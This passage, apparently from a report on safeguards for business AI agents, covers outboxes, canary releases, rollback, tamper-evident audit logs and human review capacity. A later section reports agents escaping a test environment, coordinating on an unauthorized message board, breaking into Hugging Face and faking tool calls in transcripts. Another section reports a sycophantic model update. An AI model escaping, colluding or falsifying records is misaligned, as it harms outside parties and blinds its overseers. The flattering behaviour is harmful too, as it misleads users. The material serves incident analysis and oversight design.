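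The company can still choose the safer order by paying the refund before it sends the email. If the email then fails, the customer has the money but no explanation. In the other order, a failed refund would mean the company has promised money that it hasn't paid.

An outbox can also send a message twice if the software crashes after sending it but before recording that it did. According to *When AI Agents Commit* (2026), outboxes normally deliver each message at least once, so the receiving system needs a safeguard such as the idempotency keys described earlier. Cordon won't resend a message unless there is evidence that the first attempt failed. This avoids duplicates, but a person may have to find out whether a message went out.

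### When staged work goes stale

While an effect is on hold, the facts it depends on may change. The software can check for changes just before release, but it has to determine which ones matter. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent about to put a validated set of data into live use. The record's version number goes up both when someone updates an audit field, which leaves the data safe to use, and when the data fails a later validation, which means the agent should no longer use it.

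Scripted tests on a PostgreSQL database compared two kinds of check. A version check blocks the action if the record has changed at all. A condition check blocks it only if a listed requirement no longer holds, for example that the data has passed validation. Both stopped every unsafe action that broke a listed requirement. The version check also blocked 80% of the actions where the change was harmless, while the condition check blocked none of them.

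However, the condition check missed all five hazards that the researchers had left off the list. A company that uses such a check relies on having thought of everything that could make an action unsafe.

The version check also failed when the language model supplied the version number, letting through unsafe actions in 4.9% of decisions. The models sometimes wrote a different number from the one they had seen, which could happen to match the record's new version. When the software recorded the number itself, no unsafe actions got through.

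### Staging the 40 emails

At the invented company, staging would let the agent continue its other work while its 40 daily emails wait in an outbox. A person would still approve each email, but could do so in two or three sittings and see each one beside the refund or record edit it describes.

Software could first compare each email's recipient with the customer record, trace which records the text came from, as Cordon does, and stop any email that draws on another customer's file. In the earlier cost comparison, an email that might disclose a file had an expected cost of €15.50 with approval, because approvers missed 30% of disclosures. Suppose the automatic check also misses 30%, costs almost nothing to run, and makes its mistakes independently of the approver. Only 9% of disclosures then get past both, and the expected cost falls to €5.00 per email. For 40 emails a day, the total falls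 from €620 to €200.

If the check and the approver miss the same emails, the check adds no protection. They probably miss somewhat different ones, because the check uses the source of the text, while the approver sees only the wording. Planting errors in the emails would show how much their misses overlap.

Just before sending the email, the software should confirm that the refund has gone through, that the customer's address hasn't changed, and that no colleague has already replied. A version check on the whole customer record would be too strict, because adding an unrelated note would block the email.

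If nobody approves an email within a working day, the agent should redraft it using current data. Sending it automatically would leave the company reviewing a message it could no longer stop. A customer who writes on Friday evening may therefore wait until Monday for a proper answer. To shorten the silence, the company could immediately send a fixed acknowledgment, with nothing in it from any customer's file, to the address the customer wrote from.

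## Releasing a change to a few users first

An outbox catches mistakes in single emails. But if the invented company installs a new model, rewrites the agent's instructions or updates the refund software, one mistake can affect everything the agent does from then on. Software teams run this risk whenever they update a service. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's site-reliability workbook, attributes most of Google's incidents to new software and configuration changes.

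Teams limit the damage from a bad change in several ways. A canary release sends a small share of traffic to the new version while everyone else stays on the old one. A feature flag is a setting that switches a piece of code on or off without a new release. A rollback returns the service to its previous version.

### How a canary release works

In outline, Google recommends these steps:

1. The team gives the new version a small share of traffic, say 5%. This is the canary, and the unchanged part of the service is the control.
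2. The team measures the two groups separately. If the canary fails 20% of its requests and gets 5% of the traffic, the error rate for the whole service is only 1%, which can pass for ordinary noise.
3. If the canary does much worse than the control, the team pauses the release and rolls it back, or calls an engineer to investigate.
4. If the groups look alike, the team gives the new version a larger share and compares again, until everyone has it.

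The comparison in the third step is relative. The tool described in *Canary Analysis Service* (2018) tests whether the canary is "meaningfully worse" than the control, which may itself be unhealthy. If the two groups share a database, a bad canary can also slow the control down and hide the difference. Google therefore recommends checking against fixed limits as well.

The first stage should use blunt measures such as crashes and failed requests. Later stages can use noisier ones because they have more traffic. Google suggests ranking metrics by how well they reflect problems that users notice, and keeping perhaps a dozen at most. Response time is a good choice for a website, while processor use can rise without harming users. Each extra metric also makes a false alarm more likely. With 12 independent metrics, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless release has a 46% chance of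 setting off at least one. Operators may then start ignoring the canary's alarms, much as users stop reading permission prompts.

Comparing the service before and after a full release is riskier because, for example, a Monday release would be judged against weekend traffic. Google also strongly advises running one canary at a time, since overlapping canaries make the results harder to interpret.

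*Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports that the navigation app Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents. The estimate is Waze's own and covers ordinary software, so it gives only a rough idea of what to expect with agents.

### How many requests a canary needs

The canary's failures have to exceed what chance alone would produce. For two groups of equal size, the usual approximation for the number of requests in each is

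*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is the old failure rate and *p*₂ is the new one. The team accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (5% significance) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size (80% power). The matching values from the normal distribution are 1.96 and 0.84, and the 7.85 is the square of their sum.

Suppose a service handles 1,000 requests a second and 0.1% of them fail. To detect a doubling to 0.2%, each group needs 7.85 × 0.002995 / 0.000001, or about 23,500 requests. A canary with 1% of the traffic gets ten requests a second, so it needs about 39 minutes to receive that many.

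| Failure rate rises from 0.1% to | Requests per group | Time at 1% of traffic | Extra failures in the canary | Extra failures in the same time if everyone had the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11% | 1,650,000 | 46 hours | 165 | 16,500 |
| 0.2% | 23,500 | 39 minutes | 24 | 2,350 |
| 1% | 1,060 | Under 2 minutes | 10 | 950 |

The last column overstates the canary's advantage. If everyone had the change, 23,500 requests would arrive in 24 seconds, and a before-and-after comparison could in principle reveal the doubling after the same 24 extra failures. The canary helps mostly by limiting failures while people react. If a rollback takes ten minutes, a full release causes another 600 failures and the canary only six. The totals are then about 624 and 30, so the canary reduces extra failures roughly twentyfold rather than a hundredfold.

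A team can shorten the test by comparing the canary with all the remaining traffic instead of an equal-sized control. In this example, the canary then needs only about 12,000 requests, or 20 minutes. The team should also decide in advance when to check the results. Ten evenly spaced checks, each at the 5% level, raise the chance of a false alarm to about 19%. That may be acceptable, since a false alarm only delays a good release.

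### What the canary can't see

A canary release can easily miss rare harm. If the new version does something harmful once in 100,000 requests, there is about a 21% chance that this happens at least once in 23,500 canary requests. After the full release, it would happen 864 times a day.

A canary test can end before slow harm appears. A 39-minute canary won't reveal a refund that a customer disputes next month. Google recommends that a canary last at least as long as one unit of work, and warns that a release at a quiet hour can miss faults that appear only under heavy load. Even a longer test won't reveal harm that nobody measures, such as a wrong address in a customer record.

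The invented company's agent also handles only 60 refunds a day, which makes small changes slow to detect. Detecting a rise in mistaken refunds from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 refunds per group, and someone would have to check every one. That would take more than a year if the new version handled a tenth of the refunds, and 77 days even with an equal split. The canary would therefore be useful mainly for catching severe failures. For example, it could detect a jump to 20% with about 40 refunds per group, which would take a week at a one-tenth share.

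Releasing a change to a few users first is no substitute for approving the emails. Detecting a rise in the disclosure rate from 0.1% to 0.2% would take 23,500 emails per group, or more than three years if each group sends 20 a day.

The company could get more data by giving the new version copies of past cases and comparing its proposed actions, without carrying them out, with what the old version did. Google calls a live form of this "traffic teeing". The copies must not reach real systems. Google warns that artificial traffic sent to a billing system could result in charges to actual customers.

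### When nothing triggers the fault during the rollout

In three well-known failures, a company released faulty or dangerous code gradually, but nothing triggered it until the code was everywhere.

In late July 2012, Knight Capital, which handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, installed new order-routing code on a few servers at a time to prepare for a stock exchange program that opened on August 1. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, a technician missed one of the eight servers. The new code reused a flag that had once activated an abandoned function called Power Peg, which was still on the missed server. When orders carrying the flag arrived on August 1, that server kept buying and selling shares for customers whose orders it had already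 filled. In about 45 minutes, the server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened. Nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

Knight's staff then made things worse by rolling back the new code on the seven servers where it worked correctly, while orders were still going out. Those servers still had Power Peg, so flagged orders now activated it there too. The previous version had been safe only as long as no incoming orders used the flag. Knight needed to halt the router, but the SEC found that it had no procedure for doing so.

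Knight couldn't undo most of the trades either. City AM's *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades* reported that the New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 140 stocks but canceled trades in only six. Daily Maverick reported that the exchange canceled trades priced at least 30% away from the opening price. Knight lost more than $460 million.

CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, released its main software in stages but not the updates to its threat-detection rules. On July 19, 2024, one of these updates crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to one part of the software expecting 21 inputs while another supplied only 20. Tests and several earlier updates had accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never tried to read it. The July 19 update required a specific value, which made the software read past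 the end of its data.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). This protected computers that hadn't received it yet. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows devices were affected (GeekWire, *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices*). The published fix for crashed computers was to start them in safe mode and delete the update's file. Automated repair methods followed three days later, and about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were back online by July 29.

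If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of machines first and noticed the crashes in time, about 85,000 machines would have needed repair instead of 8.5 million. It would have needed to watch for machines that stopped responding, since a crashed computer may not report an error. CrowdStrike now releases these updates to one group at a time, waits after each group, and lets customers choose when to receive them.

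A gradual rollout did not prevent the Google Cloud outage of June 12, 2025, according to Google's incident report, which is reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). Google had released new quota-checking code region by region from May 29, but the faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout. On June 12, someone made such a change, and the new policy contained blank fields. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and the quota service crashed in every region.

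Google had built in an emergency switch for this part of the code, and engineers finished applying it within 40 minutes. But the code had no feature flag, which would have let Google activate the new check gradually, starting with its own projects. Google believes it would have caught the error that way. When the service restarted in one large region, so many copies came back at once that they overloaded a database, and full recovery there took up to two hours and 40 minutes. The outage also took down Google's public status page and some customers' monitoring, which kept them from finding out what was happening.

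Google responded by requiring feature flags on all changes to critical software and by planning to distribute global data in steps. An agent's new instructions, policy documents and lists of approved payees should be released as gradually as new code. If a company tests a new agent on 1% of customers and later changes the refund policy for all of them at once, the earlier test doesn't show how the agent will behave under the new policy.

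Flags can also fail. In May 2025, a configuration change mistakenly turned one off, causing a disruption that lasted 8 hours and 42 minutes, according to Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2025).

### OpenAI's flattering update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release it.

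Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the new model's abilities and behavior generally looked good. A small number of users received the model in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned with its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. The release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI had to choose which evidence to follow, and it chose the positive evaluation and A/B test results over the testers' impressions.

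A larger A/B test probably wouldn't have helped, because the test relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences, and people often like being flattered. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI was therefore partly testing the model on the same kind of feedback that had helped cause the problem. Similarly, an agent trained to please customers could pass a canary based on customer ratings by, for example, giving refunds too freely.

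The update also combined several changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy.

OpenAI monitored the release for two days and concluded by Sunday, April 27, that something was wrong. That night, to reduce the harm quickly, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Users were exposed for up to five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, although not all of them necessarily used this model. The rollback changed only later answers, so it couldn't undo the effects of any advice that users had already followed.

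OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests, treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release even when the A/B results look good, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. Volunteers could comment on problems that no metric covers, so this seems the most useful of the changes for catching harms nobody has thought of yet. It still depends on someone taking the comments seriously, which is where the process failed in April.

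### Failed changes and AI-written code

DORA, Google's research program on software delivery, uses two measures of instability, according to the industry analyst firm RedMonk (2025). The change failure rate is the share of deployments that fail, and the rework rate is the share that are unplanned fixes for problems in live systems.

The *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025), based on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, found that AI amplifies a team's existing strengths and weaknesses. Teams using more AI still tend to have less stable software delivery, according to Google Cloud's summary of the research (2025). Google Cloud attributes this to a growing volume of changes at teams without strong automated tests, version control and fast feedback, though a survey can't settle whether that is the cause.

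The size of the effect is much less certain. The blogger 7ynk3r (2026), in *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game*, reports that a 2026 DORA study of returns on AI investment models a rise in the change failure rate from 5% to 6%. If a team also went from 100 changes a month to 120, its failures would rise from five to about seven. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports that incidents per proposed code change rose by 242.7% in the vendor's own data on 22,000 developers. 7ynk3r attributes nearly the same figure to DORA. Change failure rate and incidents per proposed change are different measures, but a rise of one fifth in the first and a more than threefold increase in the second can hardly describe the same typical team. Neither figure separates AI-written changes from the rest, so the extra failures might come from worse code or from teams releasing more than they can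 check.

CloudKitchens had not seen its code get worse. In *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, Dauginis and Chen credit careful human inspection for this, but they expect companies to need lighter safeguards as AI writes more code. CloudKitchens already puts more than 80% of its service releases through a canary.

Recovery can be slow even when the fix is to undo the change. On February 27, 2026, a configuration change to the safety filter for Google's Gemini models caused errors for customers. Google Cloud reported that automated monitoring alerted engineers after 17 minutes. They rolled the change back and added capacity, but fully restoring the service took another hour and 41 minutes. The time needed to undo was about six times the detection lag.

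### Why rollback doesn't restore data

Rolling back software changes which code runs next but does not change the stored data. arc42's *Canary deployment* explains that traffic can return to the old version immediately, but correct results also depend on whether that version can work with what the canary wrote to shared data.

Suppose a company's refund software stores amounts in euros, and a new version stores them in cents. The new version records a pending €50 refund as 5,000. If the company then rolls back, the old version reads that entry as €5,000 and may pay it. A rollback that works as designed can therefore cause a much larger error than the one it was meant to fix.

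A data migration, which converts existing records to a new format, can change the whole database in one night. A canary release gives little protection if the old and new code share that database, because the migration affects everyone's records even when only 1% of customers use the new code. Restoring an earlier snapshot would bring back the old format but erase all changes made since the snapshot.

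Developers usually handle this by adding the new field before they remove the old one. The company would create a field for cents next to the existing one for euros and have the new version fill in both, so that the old version could take over again at any time. The company would delete the old field only after the new version had proved reliable, and that deletion is the step that should wait for a person's approval.

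This protects against incompatible formats, but not against wrong values. If the new version misreads a customer's request, it writes the same mistake into both fields, and the old version then works from it. Errors can also pass from the new version to the old during the canary. Google describes a user whose first request goes to the new version and whose second, shaped by the first answer, goes to the old one. At the invented company, the new agent might save a wrong bank account and the old one might then send a refund to it. Assigning each customer to a single version would keep most such errors within that version and make the comparison cleaner.

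After a rollback, staff still have to find and correct the records that the bad version changed. They can do that only if the company recorded which version of the agent wrote each value.

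## Keeping records that allow review and reversal

The hypothetical company has to record the agent's version number and other details at the time of each action, because nobody can reliably reconstruct them later. A reviewer, who uses the audit log to judge whether an action was right, mostly needs to know what the customer asked for and what the policy allowed. An operator, who uses the log to reverse the action, needs the old values, the payment reference and a list of what happened afterwards.

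### One complete entry

Suppose a customer of the invented company buys a lamp for €30 and a shade for €20 in one order. The shade arrives cracked and the customer asks for a refund, but the agent refunds the whole €50. The refund is entry 412 in that day's log:

| Field | Entry 412 | What staff can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time and actor | March 3, 10:42, agent version 7 | Find other actions by the same faulty version |
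| Request | "The shade in order 7731 is cracked. Please refund it." | See that the customer asked for less than €50 |
| Authority | Refund policy 3: damaged items up to €100, no approval needed | Tell whether the agent broke the policy or followed a bad one |
| Arguments | Refund €50 to the original card, key 7731-shade | Tell whether the agent or the payment service got the amount wrong |
| State before | Lamp €30, shade €20, nothing refunded, order open | Restore the order or work out the right refund |
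| State after | €50 refunded, order open | Check whether anyone has changed the order since |
| Effects released | Refund confirmed, reference R-88; email still in the outbox | Find the payment to correct, or stop the email in time |
| Earlier entries used | 398 (read the order), 401 (read the message) | Trace the mistake back to what the agent had read |

Later entries have to list the earlier entries they depend on, because an entry can't list actions that haven't happened yet. When the agent closes the order as fully refunded that afternoon, entry 655 lists 412 among the entries the agent used. Software can then trace from 412 to 655, so staff know to reopen the order.

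The field for released effects also has to cover payments that time out, whose outcome is therefore uncertain. Trofimov and Novikov allow an effect to be observed as confirmed, failed or unknown. Recording a timed-out payment as failed could lead an operator to pay again. Cordon also records the status of the whole task, which Chen and colleagues use after a crash to distinguish effects that were released from those that were pending, abandoned or already compensated.

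The software between the agent and its tools should write the log, since an agent may describe its own actions wrongly. This software should record the request and arguments before the action runs and the result afterwards. If it crashes in between, staff will find an unfinished entry and can check what happened.

### Detecting changes to the log

An agent or an employee who made a mistake might later want to change the record of it. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a number of fixed length. The same text always gives the same number, and with a good function nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. The chain works like this:

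1. The software writes the first entry, *e*₁, and calculates its hash, *h*₁.
2. It calculates *h*₂ from *h*₁ and the second entry together. In general, *hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ*₋₁, *eᵢ*), so each hash depends on every entry up to that point.
3. Once an hour, the company sends the latest hash to someone outside, such as its auditor.
4. To check the log, the auditor recalculates the chain from the stored entries and compares the results with the hashes received at the time.

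If someone changes the €50 in entry 412 to €20, *h*₄₁₂ and all later hashes no longer match. Deleting or moving the entry has the same effect. But someone with full access to the log could make the change and then recalculate every hash from 412 onwards, leaving a consistent chain. That is why the company needs the third step. With hourly hashes, this works only on entries written since the last hash was sent out, which is at most about 42 entries if the agent's 1,000 actions are spread evenly over the day.

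A successful check proves only that the entries haven't changed since the company sent the hash. It can't detect an entry that was false when written, because the chain includes false entries in the same way as true ones. It also can't detect an action that nobody recorded, because the chain links the previous recorded action directly to the next one.

To find missing entries, the company has to compare the log with a record that the agent and its software don't write. If the payment service's statement lists 60 refunds and the log has 59, someone should look for the missing one. Edits to records don't appear on an outside statement, but many databases can keep their own history of changes. That history needs the same protection from the agent as the backups.

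Hash chains also make personal data harder to delete, because removing a customer's message would break the chain. The company can store the message elsewhere and put only a hash of the message combined with a random secret in the chain. It can later delete the message and the secret without breaking the chain, but after that a reviewer can't see what the customer asked for.

### Removing one action and repairing what followed

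Links between entries also make it possible to undo an old mistake without discarding everyone's work since. Security researchers developed this idea for computers that an intruder had broken into. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2010), in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, built a system for Linux called Retro. It records which files and programs each action read or changed, and repairs the damage as follows:

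1. An administrator identifies the intruder's first action.
2. Retro returns whatever that action changed to an earlier saved state, and treats the action as if it had never happened.
3. It finds the later actions that used the changed material.
4. If an action's inputs are effectively the same after the repair, Retro leaves it alone. Otherwise it runs the action again with the corrected inputs.
5. It repeats the last two steps for anything that the re-run actions influenced.

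Suppose the intruder adds an account to the password file, and a legitimate user, Alice, then logs in. Alice's login reads the altered file but depends only on her own line, which the intruder hasn't touched, so Retro doesn't need to repeat it. An earlier system, Taser, followed every possible influence of an attack and could wrongly roll back hundreds or thousands of files.

Kim and colleagues tested Retro on ten attacks, two of them real. Six of the repairs needed no help from the user, two required the user to confirm that a login belonged to the attacker, and two required the user to redo some work by hand. When a repair affects something outside the machine, Retro uses a compensating action if it has one and otherwise pauses and asks the administrator.

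All this recording made programs take 35% to 127% longer to run and added 4 to 150 gigabytes of logs a day. The low figures are for a busy website for submitting conference papers, and the high ones are for extreme workloads such as constantly rebuilding the Linux kernel. On the website, the slowdown disappeared once Retro had a dedicated processor core.

Once Retro deletes the relevant logs, it can't undo an intrusion, so disk space limits how far back it can go. Kim and colleagues estimated that a two-terabyte disk would hold about a year of logs for the conference site. At 150 gigabytes of logs a day, the same disk would fill up in under two weeks. Kim and colleagues also assumed that the intruder hadn't tampered with Retro's logs.

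Chandra, Kim and colleagues (2011), in *Intrusion recovery for database-backed web applications*, extended the approach to websites with a system called Warp. Most usefully, it lets an administrator undo an attack without having to find it. The administrator applies a security fix retroactively, and Warp rolls back the affected database rows and replays the legitimate actions as if the fix had always been there. On MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, Warp recovered from a range of common attacks with little input from users. It reduced the number of requests the server could handle by 24% to 27% and stored 2 to 3.2 gigabytes a day.

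The invented company could use the same method after its agent has misread a refund policy for a month. It would correct the instructions, rerun all 1,800 refund decisions without paying out any refunds, and have staff check only the decisions that changed. That should be far less work than rechecking every decision, provided the log recorded the information available to the agent each time.

Agents are harder to rerun than ordinary software, because a language model may answer the same request differently the second time. Some of the 1,800 decisions would change by chance. The company could estimate how many by rerunning a sample with the old instructions too. The new decisions should remain proposals until someone approves them, since the company could pay customers twice if it carried them out automatically.

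### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page report, and the research organizations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigation was an unusually large test of whether people can use records to work out what agents did.

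METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of a message board that the agents set up without permission. About 1,200 agents used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Because the transcripts included the agents' reasoning, the investigators could look for motives. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored, and that many knew the attack was outside their task.

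OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. These covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. It later supplied a larger set by searching for agents that had used the message board. To test whether that set was complete, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had posted each one. An analysis agent found the action for 93 and traced six more to a likely agent but not to a particular action. The invented company could test its own log the same way, by picking 100 changed customer records at random and looking for the log entry for each change.

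Even the larger set gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had happened to see a clock. The transcripts were also missing an estimated 3% to 4% of what agents did after finding the board, because some activity disappeared when the agents' environments reset. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR thought it unlikely that they had altered the messages but couldn't rule it out.

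More worryingly, at least 96 transcripts contained faked tool calls, which showed a different command from the one that had run. The fakes METR found were small and obvious tests, but it couldn't exclude subtler ones. OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs shown to its graders or monitors. Both accounts can be right if those logs differ from the transcripts METR received, or if OpenAI hadn't observed the same fakes. A hash chain wouldn't have exposed the fakes, because the false command was in the transcript from the start.

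OpenAI also had useful records well before it understood them. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a test in which agents were using an improvised message board. On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. After another alert on July 5, OpenAI took the compromised service offline and rebuilt it, but the leaders of its incident response didn't realize what the message board meant. Tests resumed on July 7. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these and other signals as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

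The agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13, but OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity until July 19. It linked that activity to the Hugging Face breach the next day, after finding Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the breach. Neither company's records alone had been enough to establish the link. OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, although it designed that monitoring knowing what had happened.

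The investigators couldn't read all this material themselves, so they left much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Those agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. OpenAI also chose which dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information. METR acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of its drafting decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

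### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act imposes logging and oversight duties on high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Four articles matter here:

- Article 12 requires a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system disregard, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely.
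- Article 19 requires the provider to keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.
- Article 26 gives the organization using the system the same duty for logs under its own control. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how they are used, such as in hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as toys.

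The invented company's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, so the company would be keeping its log by choice. Entry 412 also goes further than Article 12, which doesn't specifically require logs to record the earlier state or links between actions. A high-risk system could therefore have a lawful log that doesn't let anyone reverse its actions. The six-month minimum may also be too short. If the company deleted its logs after six months, staff who discovered the mistaken refund in the seventh would have no record of it there.

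## Whether human review keeps up with the volume

A log helps people reverse mistakes only if someone reads it in time. At the invented company, 240 record edits and 60 refunds go ahead without approval each day, so 300 changes need review afterwards. Each check takes four minutes because the reviewer has to look up what the customer asked for. One reviewer can check 120 changes in an eight-hour day.

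### How the backlog overtakes the undo window

The reviewer checks 120 changes a day, and the queue grows by 180. If the reviewer works through it in order, a change from day *t* has about 180*t* others ahead of it and waits 180*t*/120 = 1.5*t* days. Suppose the company can undo a change for 30 days. The reviewer reaches changes from day 20 on day 50, when that period ends. After that, every mistake the reviewer finds is too old to undo.

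With *a* changes a day, *c* checks a day and an undo window of *W* days, the wait reaches the window for changes made on day *Wc*/(*a* − *c*). The company can add reviewers, shorten the checks or let the agent do less:

| Arrangement | Changes per day | Checks per day | Wait reaches 30 days for changes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, four-minute checks | 300 | 120 | Day 20 |
| Two reviewers | 300 | 240 | Day 120 |
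| One reviewer, two-minute checks | 300 | 240 | Day 120 |
| One reviewer, half as many changes | 150 | 120 | Day 120 |
| One reviewer, 96-second checks | 300 | 300 | Never, if nothing interrupts the reviewer |
| Three reviewers | 300 | 360 | Never |

Doubling the number of reviewers, halving the time each check takes, or halving the number of changes gains the same 100 days, though shorter checks probably miss more.

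The table assumes that reviewers work whenever the agent does. If the agent runs seven days a week and reviewers work five, three reviewers can check only 1,800 of the week's 2,100 changes, so the company needs a fourth.

A company that can't afford four reviewers would do better to review a random sample of each day's changes than to work through the queue in order. A reviewer who samples 120 of the day's 300 changes checks only 40% of them, but does so while the company can still undo them.

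### What a sample finds

If one of the day's 300 changes is a grave error, a random sample of 120 has a 40% chance of including it. If the same fault caused three errors that day, the chance of including at least one is about 78% (1 − 0.6³). If a fault causes one error every day, the daily samples have a 92% chance of including at least one within five days. Once the reviewer finds one case, staff can search the log for the others.

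A one-off disaster gives the reviewer only one chance. If the sample misses it, checking more of the following days' changes doesn't help.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) calculates how many random audits it takes to find at least one failure. If a share *f* of cases is faulty, a chance *P* of finding at least one requires ln(1 − *P*)/ln(1 − *f*) checks. The paper's audits test whether researchers understand the work they have accepted from AI, but the formula is general. The last row below applies it to a much rarer fault.

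| Share of cases with the fault | Checks for a 50% chance | Checks for a 90% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 0.01% | About 6,900 | About 23,000 | About 46,000 |

Within a day, the invented company's reviewer would find a fault that affects 5% of changes. The reviewer would need more than a year to have a 99% chance of finding one that affects 0.01%, and by then the harm would have happened. These figures hold only if the reviewer recognizes every fault they see. Sampling is therefore a good way to find a misread policy, but a poor substitute for approving the emails in advance.

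### Review load in software teams

The best measurements come from software teams, because AI now writes much of their code and their tools record who reviewed it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

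| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. The company's total volume grew 3.1-fold but its number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly.

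The company may simply have dropped reviews it didn't need. Many human reviews had been approvals without comment, and AI reviewers took over some of the rest. He and colleagues also checked whether authors had to repair their AI-written code more often. Within a week of such a change, authors were more likely to open a bug fix, but they were about equally more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have just been busier.

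These measures may be unable to show whether review is keeping up. A team reverts a change only after someone notices that it is bad. If the share of bad changes doubled from 1% to 2% while the share that people catch fell from 80% to 40%, the revert rate would stay at 0.8%. The merge rate is even less informative, because lenient reviewers merge more. He et al. call it essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that nobody merged rose from 9% to 15%. They claim only to have found evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and the data don't support a stronger claim.

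The company also never cleared its queue for careful review. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with written human comments took about 63 hours or more from start to finish. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Average delays fell only because the company let more work bypass the queue.

Bodkin and colleagues found that review comments also became sparser in open-source projects at 224 organizations that develop AI. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the typical regular contributor's code output grew by 183%. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate on pull requests with traces of AI use, and to 46% on the others. Together, these figures suggest that reviewers wrote roughly as many comments as before, spread over nearly three times as much code. But AI-written code may be wordier, which would lower comments per line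 even if reviewers were just as careful.

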